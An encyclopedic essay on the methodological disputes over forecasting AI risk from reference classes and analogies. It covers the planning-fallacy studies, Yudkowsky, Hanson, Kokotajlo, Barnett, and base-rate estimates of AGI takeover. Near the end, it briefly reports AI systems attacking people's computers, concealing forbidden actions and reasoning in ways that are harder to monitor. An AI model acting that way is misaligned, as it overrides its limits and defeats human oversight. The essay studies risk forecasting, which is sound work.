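# Critiques of forecasting AI risk by analogy and reference class

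## When do past cases support a forecast?

Forecasts of how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be often rest on comparisons with the human brain, the Industrial Revolution, the arrival of a new species, or the many failed prophecies about the end of the world. Some forecasters pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that they judge similar to the new one and whose outcomes they can count. They then work out the *base rate*, which is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. Others have only one or two earlier cases and argue by analogy.

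Forecasting AI risk from past cases has critics at both ends of the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction, has argued since 2008 that surface resemblance is a poor guide to how such a system will behave. He has also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's set of cases with one that suits its own conclusion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticizes confident predictions that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, will arrive soon.

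Yudkowsky accepts that counting past cases works in one well-studied setting, that of students and their deadlines, but he disputes how far the result holds beyond it.

### The planning experiments

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for the common tendency to stay confident that one's own project will run to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Planners can work from the details of their task or from how long similar tasks took, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that planners tend to rely on the details.

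In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the *inside view*, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. They defined the *outside view* as ignoring the details of the case, without trying to predict its history step by step, and looking instead at the statistics of "a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". The outside view as first defined was therefore *reference class forecasting*, which means predicting an outcome from its base rate in a reference class.

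Yudkowsky relies on two experimental results, which he describes in *Planning Fallacy* (2007) and credits to the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues. The first comes from *Inside the Planning Fallacy* (2002), a chapter by Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. One group of people described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group only said when they expected to finish, which was on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. Planning in detail made people's predictions more than three days earlier but made no difference to when they finished.

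The second result comes from a cross-cultural study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished that one day before the deadline too, but they had not used this experience in their predictions.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when the students imagined everything going as badly as possible, fewer than half met the date they gave. Students who predicted later dates did tend to hand in later (the correlation was 0.77), so the forecasts gave roughly the right order of completion even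 though the dates were wrong.

In another of the 1994 studies, students thought aloud while they made a forecast. On average, about 74 per cent of their remarks were about how the project would go, and 7 per cent were about things they had done before.

### One student's homework

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, illustrates the remedy with a hypothetical student who planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early.

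The forecaster first chooses the class, here the student's own earlier assignments. The student finished these 1, 1 and 2 days early, so the most common outcome is 1 day and the mean is about 1.3. The forecaster then predicts that the student will finish the new assignment about one day early, giving no weight to the plan of 8 days or to the student's reasons for thinking this time will be different. Jason Collins, in *The outside view*, describes the procedure as a model with a single input, the average outcome of past cases. In the simplest version, that average is the forecast.

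Even with so small a record, a forecaster has to choose what to count. A forecaster could average the number of days by which the student missed each plan (9, 8 and 8) and subtract that from the new plan. That gives a finish about eight hours after the deadline instead of about a day before it. The choice matters little here, because both methods give nearly the same answer and both answers are far from the planned 8 days.

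The method needs a database of past cases when it is applied to large building projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, has assembled one, and planners have used it for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line. Such forecasts draw on regularities like the one Collins cites, that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 per cent. Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for personal planning and some small organisations, but thought it would not rescue projects on the scale of Denver's international airport, which opened 16 months late.

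### The same barrel

Yudkowsky compares the new assignment to one more ball drawn from a barrel whose contents earlier draws have shown. The comparison justifies ignoring everything the student knows about the assignment only if two conditions hold. First, the process that produced the old cases must also produce the new one, which here means the same student, with the same habits, facing the same sort of deadline. Second, the new case must differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the process works, as long as it hasn't changed.

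In Yudkowsky's imagined example, the forecaster knows of 157 cases besides the one student's, and these give grounds for the prediction. In another 121 cases, picturing the details made students more optimistic, which gives the forecaster a separate reason to refuse to hear more about the plan.

Yudkowsky was responding to people on LessWrong, the discussion site where his essay appeared, who had begun to dismiss arguments about self-improving AI by citing the outside view. They compared such AI with past events and treated any further reasoning about how it would work as suspect. But the evidence that further reasoning makes forecasts worse came from forecasts about homework and shopping. It does not show that reasoning about how an AI works makes forecasts about AI worse, and Yudkowsky saw no other evidence that it does.

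The economist Robin Hanson, one of the people he had in mind, replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. Hanson also thought the inside and outside views were ends of a continuum. In his account, an outside view uses categories close to the surface, whose usefulness is widely known, while an inside view uses more internal categories and longer chains of inference. Either view should be judged by how well grounded its categories are.

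The barrel condition is harder to meet than the homework example suggests. In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. The students recalled that they typically finished short assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. Those with one week finished the tutorial after 4.3 days on average, about three days early, and those with two weeks finished after 9.1 days, about five days early. A forecast based on the students' recalled record would have been, in the researchers' words, "far too pessimistic". Perhaps an hour's tutorial is easier to finish early than ordinary coursework, or perhaps the students misremembered their habits.

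The same experiment tested whether attention to the record improves a forecast. The results for the three groups were:

| What students did before forecasting | Average optimism | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.3 days | 1.8 days |
| Recalled when they had finished past assignments | 1.0 day | 2.0 days |
| Recalled this, then wrote a scenario in which they finished the tutorial at their typical time | 0.1 day | 1.9 days |

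When students only recalled past tasks, their forecasts barely changed. When they also linked those tasks to the present one, their forecasts were no longer optimistic on average, but the typical error was as large as before because some students now overestimated the time they needed while others underestimated it. Other people who forecast for these students made more use of the students' past record, but they overestimated how long the students would take. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice in *Planning Fallacy* to ask an experienced outsider. Past cases can correct optimism, but whether they also make a forecast more accurate depends on how well the reference class fits.

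### Telling a reference class from an analogy

An argument by analogy has a different form:

1. A has properties P₁ to Pₙ, and it also has property Q.
2. B has properties P₁ to Pₙ.
3. So B probably has Q.

One argument compares AI to a new species. Humans were a newly intelligent species and came to dominate the others, so advanced AI, which would be a new kind of intelligence, may come to dominate humans. This argument relies on one past case, not a frequency. Its conclusion is only as strong as the connection between being newly intelligent and coming to dominate, and that connection needs a separate argument.

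People often present such arguments as reference class forecasts. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a test for telling them apart, in a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The forecaster compares the new case with the members of the class, and then compares the members with each other. If the new case is further from them than they are from one another, the argument is an analogy, whatever its author calls it. Write d for the degree of difference between two cases. Reference class forecasting then requires, roughly, that

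d(new case, old case) ≤ d(old case, another old case).

A student's first three homework assignments can support a forecast about the fourth. In Yudkowsky's example of a failure, a forecaster picks five historical events that all ended the same way and argues that a sixth belongs with them. Kokotajlo accepted the point and amended his essay to say that a reference class needs a larger sample and much closer similarity than an analogy does.

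The weak spot is d, because nobody has a neutral measure of how different two events are, and the answer depends on which features are listed. Buehler's tutorial would have passed on any sensible list drawn up beforehand (short, set by the university, due on a fixed date), yet a forecast from the students' record would still have been days out, so a pass is weak evidence. A plain failure is more useful because it shows that the planning experiments don't support the analogy's conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs some other support.

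### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but by 2021 he thought the term was doing more harm than good. His essay opens with a remark he had heard, that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI ability once AGI exists) must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more effective if there were many past takeoffs to learn from.

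From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people were doing when they said they were taking the outside view:

| Method | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often similar events had the outcome |
| Trend extrapolation | Extends a past series, such as gross world product |
| Combining methods | Averages several answers, with weights set by intuition |
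| Bias correction | Shifts an estimate to offset a suspected bias |
| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of a survey, a market or conventional wisdom |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Marks a claim down because it sounds like science fiction |
| Priors | Starts from a probability given before the specific evidence, sometimes on intuition alone |

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included causal models of how a thing works internally, vivid imagining, and trust in a few chosen people. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

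Kokotajlo's main complaint, more than confusion, was that the shared name gives everything else in the table the credibility of reference class forecasting, which is supported by experiments. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. Bias correction is one example of this borrowed credibility. Someone suspects that people around them are biased towards early dates for AGI, and so moves their own estimate later, "in accordance with the outside view". But they choose the size of the move by intuition and have not looked for biases that pull the other way. In the planning research, the correction came from a record of outcomes. Kokotajlo also often met forecasters who mixed some outside-view methods with some inside-view ones and set the weights by intuition, and he denied that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support this approach.

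He considered asking people to return to the original meaning, but instead proposed that they stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using, such as "trend extrapolation", "deference", "analogy" or "wild guess". He thought each of these methods, even the anti-weirdness heuristic, was appropriate in some situations. Naming the method makes it easier to question, because anyone who claims to use a reference class has to say which class and why they chose it.

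Two later reviewers on LessWrong defended the broad term "outside view". One had found the distinction a great help in forming accurate beliefs and thought a permanent ban far too strong, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and those words still refer to something real. This reviewer preferred a milder rule, under which speakers would pause and consider saying something more specific, and listeners would ask what they mean. The reviewer also recalled that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had mostly made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the milder rule very sensible but stood by his own, saying he had heard from other people that the slogan helped. Both were relying on recollection, and Kokotajlo suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out.

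The other reviewer liked the essay but kept using both terms as names for two families of reasoning. "Outside view" reasoning looks at patterns and the general shape of things, while "inside view" reasoning looks at mechanisms and specific claims about how things work. In this usage, neither family is better, and the outside view has no special backing from science. This answers most of Kokotajlo's complaint, because calling an argument an "outside view" no longer gives it unearned authority. The same reviewer agreed with him that calling Hanson's projection from farming and industry to AI an "outside view" had overstated the strength of the reasoning behind it.

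## Can resemblance tell us how an AI system will behave?

Yudkowsky distinguished analogies from reference classes long before his 2021 test. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a mailing-list message to Hanson, he applied an early form of his barrel condition and wrote that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. He said that analogies were different from reference classes and that people tended to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson objected that the research they were discussing did not require such similarity.

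In June 2008 Yudkowsky published an essay on why he distrusted analogies in general, and his main example was AI.

### The law of similarity

The essay borrows the term "Law of Similarity" from the study of magic, where it means the belief that similar things are connected, for example that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. Yudkowsky thought that some AI developers relied on the same belief when they expected a program to be intelligent because it used a neural network, "just like the human brain". A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.

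He replied that the units resemble real neurons about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. Earthworms have neurons too, so neurons alone are not enough for human intelligence. More importantly, a machine that matches the brain in one respect need not match it in any other, unless it is as similar to human brains as they are to each other. He called hoping otherwise "science by voodoo doll".

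A computer chip illustrates the kind of explanation Yudkowsky wanted. The chip can add because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that its transistors, if they work as specified, will carry it out. Its beads of solder look a little like the beads on an abacus, which is also used to add, but the proof doesn't depend on that resemblance, and the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. Yudkowsky asked the builders of neural networks for a comparable explanation of what they meant by intelligence and how their program would produce it, without pointing to a human brain. He wrote that nobody who failed to answer would succeed in designing an AI.

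His general claim was that no law requires two things that share one property to share another. Someone who argues from a likeness also learns little when the argument fails. If a chip adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the designer can look for the faulty step. But if a brain-like network turns out not to think, there is no faulty step to find, because its likeness to a brain never explained why it should think.

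As a teenager, Yudkowsky had called his alternative "simulation over similarity". It meant asking why a thing happens and being able to trace the process inside it. He granted that things alike in some ways are often alike in others, but thought that anyone who can rely on this usually already knows something about how those things work inside and why the likeness holds.

In a follow-up essay, he wrote that analogies are more likely to work for simple objects than for complex ones, and less likely to work when success requires very particular conditions or when the person drawing the analogy knows little about the mechanism. Someone who once crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably push another log across, but nobody could build a toaster oven this way. Analogies also work well in mathematics, because you can take an idea from one theorem and then prove another independently.

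### Sleep, death and a candle

Yudkowsky also gives the example of an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*. Sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are also opposites, and death comes from life. So life must come from death, and the souls of the dead must exist somewhere in the meantime.

In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a Plato who has read the planning research. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, says that death and sleep are different, this Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his own project is special. Phaecrinon then compares death instead to a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. Plato says life is self-evidently cyclical, since people are weak when young, then strong, then weak again, like the Sun over a day. Phaecrinon answers that calling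 several things "cyclical" does not put them in the same reference class.

No observation would show whether life is "more importantly similar" to sleep or to a candle. If the two argued instead about what happens inside a person who thinks or dies, they would at least be making claims that someone might test. Phaecrinon points to the engineers who first landed people on the Moon. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel can do that, and the engineers found one by calculating how the parts would behave together, because counting earlier landings could not have led them to it.

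Plato reasonably replies that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have a long record of success, which is itself a past frequency. He asks why anyone should trust reasoning about mechanisms where no such record exists. Phaecrinon concedes that such reasoning is far less certain about a new and poorly understood process than the outside view is about Christmas shopping, and that sometimes neither will work. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who says that two people who agree to argue about mechanisms may only be agreeing on a foolish method, and that either of the rival analogies might be more reliable than their arguments.

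### Proof and evidence

No law links one shared property to another, so resemblance cannot prove how an AI system will behave, but it can still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the shared property occurs in things that have the feature being predicted, compared with things that lack it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 things have feature B, so the prior for B is 10 per cent. Property A occurs in 80 per cent of the things with B (80 things) and 20 per cent of the things without B (180 things). Of these 260 things with A, 80 have B, or 31 per cent. Seeing A roughly triples the probability of B, but B is still more likely to be absent than present. The table gives this case and two variations, all with invented numbers.

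| Prior for B | A among things with B | A among things without B | Probability of B after seeing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |

In the second row, the resemblance provides no evidence, because A is equally common in both groups. Yudkowsky's earthworm brings the brain analogy closer to this case, because it is an unintelligent thing with neurons. But neurons are still some evidence of intelligence, since every human has them and rocks and trees don't. The third row fits his remark about particular conditions. If very few possible programs think, a program's resemblance to a brain can be evidence that it thinks, even though it probably doesn't.

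This rule is hard to apply to AI because the percentages are hard to find. Counts of animals measure how often neurons and intelligence occur together in creatures that share ancestors and a chemistry, and they may be poor evidence about software. In 2008 nobody had a set of thinking machines to count, so a forecaster had to estimate the percentages from some idea of what neurons contribute to thought, and that idea is already a rough causal model.

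### What became of the neural networks

Neural networks now do advanced intellectual work, and the people who build them still cannot fully explain how. Anthropic has a team that studies the internal workings of its Claude models. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team once aimed mainly to understand network mechanisms fully, by breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

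Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. But even if he is right about the largest models, researchers could explain the models' abilities only after the models had them. Yudkowsky was wrong when he said the explanation must come first. In a 2023 TED talk, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do.

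Developers design a training procedure, and the procedure finds the program. If "designing" means designing the program itself, the 2008 sentence is true but useless as a forecast, because developers can get an AI without designing one in that sense. They could also measure how well a network did a task, change the training and measure again, so they turned out not to need the kind of debugging a chip designer does.

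The episode's lesson about the brain analogy is less clear. On one reading, the analogy was a good guess. Brains are networks of neurons and they think, so networks were a sensible place to look for machine intelligence, and people who took the likeness seriously backed the right technology while Yudkowsky was deriding it. Such a guess doesn't need proof as long as someone goes on to test it.

On the other reading, the networks succeeded for reasons the analogy did not identify. The large language models behind today's chatbots learned by predicting the next piece of text, using enormous amounts of data and computing power. Their training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce its error. A developer who copied only the brain's parallel wiring would have had none of this, and the same network trained only on chess would not have acquired broad abilities.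 Yudkowsky's defenders say he was attacking people who expected intelligence from the wiring alone. In the comments he did name one such company, Artificial Development, and he expressed respect for researchers who knew what gradient descent was and wasn't good for.

His follow-up essay suggested that perhaps brains perform well because of the long selection pressure that shaped them, and that neurons are merely what evolution had to work with. That guess now looks better than his scorn. Training is also a long process of keeping what works. But he did not make the useful prediction that heavy training of large networks would produce intelligence.

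Both readings can be partly right, because a resemblance can suggest a promising design without explaining why it will work. We also can't infer from one success how often such guesses are right. The flapping-wing aircraft in Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, for example, copied birds but did not fly.

### Hanson on hammers

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface and depth. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he described every comparison as a choice of *abstraction*, meaning a description that leaves out some details to bring out others. His example is a hammer. To calculate the energy of its blow, a person needs its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, they need to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. Volume and mass matter when judging the burden of adding it to a tool kit, and texture and colour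 matter when judging it as wall decoration.

A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, which matters for decorating a wall but not for packing a tool kit. For Hanson, whether a feature is deep or shallow therefore depends on the purpose, and an analogy is bad when its abstraction gives too little insight for that purpose. He thought the economics of innovation and growth offered suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were alike in relevant ways. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of *optimization*, the search for arrangements that achieve a goal.

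Yudkowsky's own account of "surface", in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), is closer to Hanson's than their quarrel suggests. He was suspicious of extending a pattern past a change in its causes. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But the trend came from human engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason to extend it unchanged into a time when far faster artificial minds design the chips. The trend was an adequate basis for the first forecast but a superficial one for the second. Both men therefore think the value of a comparison depends on what it is used for, and Yudkowsky adds the practical check of asking whether the old causes will still be at work.

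### Forecasts without numbers

Yudkowsky offered a modest alternative to analogy, which he calls the weak inside view. A forecaster reasons about causes, predicts only the direction of a change, and trusts the result over an extrapolated trend only if the causal reasoning goes deeper and its support is "sufficiently lopsided". For example, he argued that technological progress ought to speed up if minds running a million times faster than human ones replaced the engineers. He would not say by how much or whether growth would still be exponential, and he did not claim to know when AI would begin to improve itself.

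*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), a later LessWrong essay, shows where such a method might fit. Past cases work best for estimating how long a textbook will take, and detailed calculation for choosing a spacecraft that will land on the Moon. For a process that is unlike others and whose causes nobody understands well, the right approach "remains a matter of debate", and Yudkowsky recommends the weak inside view.

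A commenter disputed even his simple example, pointing out that computers already did much of the work of designing new chips and that each generation was harder to design than the last. More machine intelligence was going into each doubling just to keep the pace steady, so faster designers might not produce faster doubling. The commenter also recalled that people who planned around their own theories of progress had tended to fail, while those who followed the graph did well. Yudkowsky answered that, if so, chips would still take ten years to become a hundred times faster even if their designers could do ten million years of human thinking in that time. He found this absurd but said he did not know how to take the disagreement further, although his method was meant to make such disputes easier to settle.

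Another commenter noted that a forecast without a date is also hard to refute, because its author can always say that the event has not happened yet. The method also has no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how causal reasoning had fared when it clashed with extrapolation, and admitted that he could not think of a case. Plato's question from the dialogue applies here, since nobody has shown that this kind of reasoning can be trusted as engineers' calculations can.

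The closest substitute for a track record of the method is that of its author, Yudkowsky. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, calls his record "at best fairly mixed". At about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

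In 2008 he still pictured a few programmers who would find some deep insights, write an AI in a basement with little computing power and set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Hanson did not foresee modern neural networks either, but Garfinkel judges that Hanson's side of the debate fits later progress better.

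Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky has also disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. The 2008 forecast is harder to dismiss because he made it while he was recommending causal reasoning over analogy. Garfinkel lists the main reasons he found for the forecast: a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, a small change in brain structure separates people from chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the human mind despite being a simple process. Yudkowsky took these to be facts about what intelligence requires. But each one uses biology to draw a conclusion about software, which is justified only if the same causes operate in both.

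### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics and future of AI, directed the complaint about analogies at people who warn of AI risk. He collected ten comparisons from the debate. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likened building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to serve us. In another, Yudkowsky compared an AI to an unseen actress playing a friendly character. Barnett thought such comparisons give people a detailed picture of future AI that nobody has argued for.

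Barnett discussed at more length Cotra's comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear its owner's face off as an adult. He asked why the comparison should be with a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the choice between them determines whether the listener expects an attack. He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows that good treatment *might* fail to produce a safe AI, but it gives no reason to think that this is likely.

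Barnett made the same objection to a common comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet the humans it produced do not try to maximize their descendants. By analogy, an AI may end up with goals other than those its developers trained it for. Barnett asked why AI training should be compared with evolution rather than with the learning a person does in one lifetime. He also cited the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope argues that because people learn throughout their lives, an ancient human and a modern one are more like two systems trained separately on different data. His objection does not change the fact that selection for descendants did not produce minds that aim at having them. But that is one case, so it cannot show how often a mismatch will arise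 in AI.

Barnett wanted people to use analogies for explanation and to argue from specific claims about AI systems. He wanted anyone who did argue from past cases to look for all the relevant ones, including those that don't support their conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later made a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They say that it offers "vague theoretical arguments", illustrated with parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. The three are not neutral, since they report that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

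One reader of the 2024 essay defended the chimpanzee analogy, arguing that many people assume an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it like a well-raised child, and that the analogy reminds them that appearances can deceive. The reader suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain which is closer. Barnett replied that he saw no strong reason to think that appearances *were* deceiving with AI.

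In place of an analogy, Barnett described the future he expected, in which developers shape AIs to fill human roles, customers demand trustworthy ones and oversight grows. He said that this picture was not an argument, but he also called it "a straightforward extrapolation of current trends". David Manheim, who works on AI policy and risk, answered that Barnett had given no explicit model of how the trends work and no concrete predictions, and called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Calling an extrapolation straightforward relies on a comparison between the future and the recent past, and because that comparison is unstated, it is harder to criticize than an open analogy.

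Manheim's objection is stronger now because the trends have pointed in different directions. Developers do train their models to be helpful, as Barnett said. But Lindsey also reports that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's newest model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. A forecaster could extend the first trend and expect trustworthy AI, or extend the others and expect AI that is harder to control, so choosing between them requires some account of what is driving each trend and whether it will last.

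## Can competing reference classes settle how dangerous AI is?

A LessWrong blogger called taw thought past cases had already ruled out the Singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion. The blogger classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and wrote that this class is huge and none of its beliefs has come true. taw gave beliefs in almost all-powerful beings the same success rate, 0 per cent, and then invited readers to find any reference class in which superhuman AI was likely.

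Some readers pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, so the success rate was not zero. One suggested using the class of things people expected science never to do, such as build flying machines. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero too. He then told taw to make the next move in "Reference Class Tennis".

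### Three classes, three forecasts

Hanson used a third class, the shifts to farming and then to industry. Each had made the economy grow much faster, and he projected another jump of the same kind. In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky added his own class to show what playing the game would look like.

| Forecaster | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | No new world arrives |
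| Hanson | Jumps in economic growth, such as farming and industry | The economy doubles every one to two weeks |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the start of design by humans instead of by evolution | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

He then declined to argue over which reference class fits. If one AI rapidly improves itself in one place, he wrote, people will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life and unlike farming. If the whole economy speeds up instead, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will say it was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Whatever happens, one class will look right, but only after the forecast is no longer needed.

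AI lacks a reference class that everyone would have accepted beforehand. A student who always finishes essays a day early has such a class in their past essays. If the student hands in the next essay eight days early, people will still say afterwards that this essay was different, so hindsight alone can't be the problem. taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky had no agreed way of choosing between their classes, which meant that each forecast depended mostly on the choice of class.

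Rival reference classes sometimes support the same conclusion on an important question. One reader remarked that an economy doubling every week or two would already count as an explosion, and that Hanson and Yudkowsky might differ mainly over whether it would begin in one laboratory or spread across many firms. Both of their classes imply that AI could transform the world abruptly, but they lead to different conclusions about whether a single AI could overpower everyone else.

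### Is "unprecedented" a class too?

In their 2005 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to serve as a reference class. Hanson replied that such claims form a class themselves. A researcher could collect past predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented, then count how many came true and how long they took. Hanson thought this would give a useful estimate even with no other information about AI.

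Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already knew roughly what he would find in that class when he chose it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of cases, so anyone counting them would have to decide which ones belonged, and would probably remember those that suited their thesis. For Yudkowsky, a real outside view meant looking up "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

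A researcher could answer part of this objection by setting the rules for which cases to include before looking at any outcomes. The result would still be only a prior for the bare claim that something is unprecedented, and the researcher should revise it using evidence about how AI works.

Years later another LessWrong user accused Yudkowsky of winning at reference class tennis while pretending not to play. According to this user, Yudkowsky had just declared that AI belongs to the class of things people should reason about in detail, ignoring how similar things turned out. Someone replied that, by this logic, bald is a hair colour. That reply is fair for someone who makes no forecast, but Yudkowsky does make one. If no past case resembles advanced AI, then people can't cite the long record of failed doomsday prophecies as reassurance or the extinctions that humans caused as a warning, and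 the case for danger has to rest on something other than precedent.

A more recent critic called the premise that "AI is different" self-sealing, because its defenders can set aside any base rate by imagining a more capable AI. A reader replied that AI has a much clearer mechanism for automating human mental work than electricity or the telephone had. This reply is stronger than a general appeal to novelty because the reader named the difference that is supposed to matter, so other people can check it.

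### Counting many classes at once

A forecaster can try many reference classes instead of defending one, and see how much the answers differ. Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. He got priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. Three of his classes, with figures for a fifty-year period, show where the spread comes from.

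| Reference class | What he estimated | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out because of a more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction from asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism and similar threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that an invention people might have feared causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |

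The averages for the first two classes differ more than a thousandfold, and each class can also be defined in several ways. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50 per cent if humans are the only member of the class. Freitas-Groff also considered a class of all eight living species of great ape. He knew of no other ape that had driven a species extinct, so he divided the 50 per cent by eight and got 6.25 per cent. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. All three calculations use the same fossil record and differ only in how clever an animal has to be to count as a precedent for AGI.

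He thought an estimate based on the known threats was probably too low, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident, and an AGI might pursue goals while an asteroid does not. But scientists have at least some data about asteroids, and a forecaster might lower the estimate for AGI because it is more speculative.

For inventions he started from a prior known as Beta(0.5, 0.5). Before any evidence, it gives an average extinction rate of 50 per cent, with most of the weight close to 0 or 100 per cent. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the average estimate becomes

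0.5 / (*n* + 1).

With 7 inventions, the estimated risk is 0.5/8, or 6.25 per cent, and with 81 it is 0.5/82, or 0.61 per cent. A forecaster who lists every threatening invention separately therefore gets about a tenth of the risk found by one who recognises only a handful, although both describe the same history. Freitas-Groff grouped the inventions into broad categories and got 5 per cent.

The starting prior also matters. A forecaster who began by treating every extinction rate as equally likely would get 1/(*n* + 2), which is 11 per cent for 7 inventions. A record this short rules out very little, since even if each invention had a 48 per cent chance of ending humanity, people would still survive all seven about one time in a hundred. The number of extinctions counted also had to be zero, because an extinction would have left no one to count it. Freitas-Groff thought the figure from inventions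 should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because it ignores all other evidence, including how long humans have already survived.

Combining the classes also requires choosing how to average their estimates. His ordinary weighted average is about 4 per cent. A geometric mean, in which very small estimates count for much more, gives about 0.03 per cent. He set the weights partly by intuition and invited readers to change them.

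Freitas-Groff knew about the tennis objection and found it "informative but not all that damning". He argued that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows what a forecaster must believe to reach a high or low number. The more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. He opposed using reference classes to silence objections and wanted them to be "a start rather than an end to the conversation".

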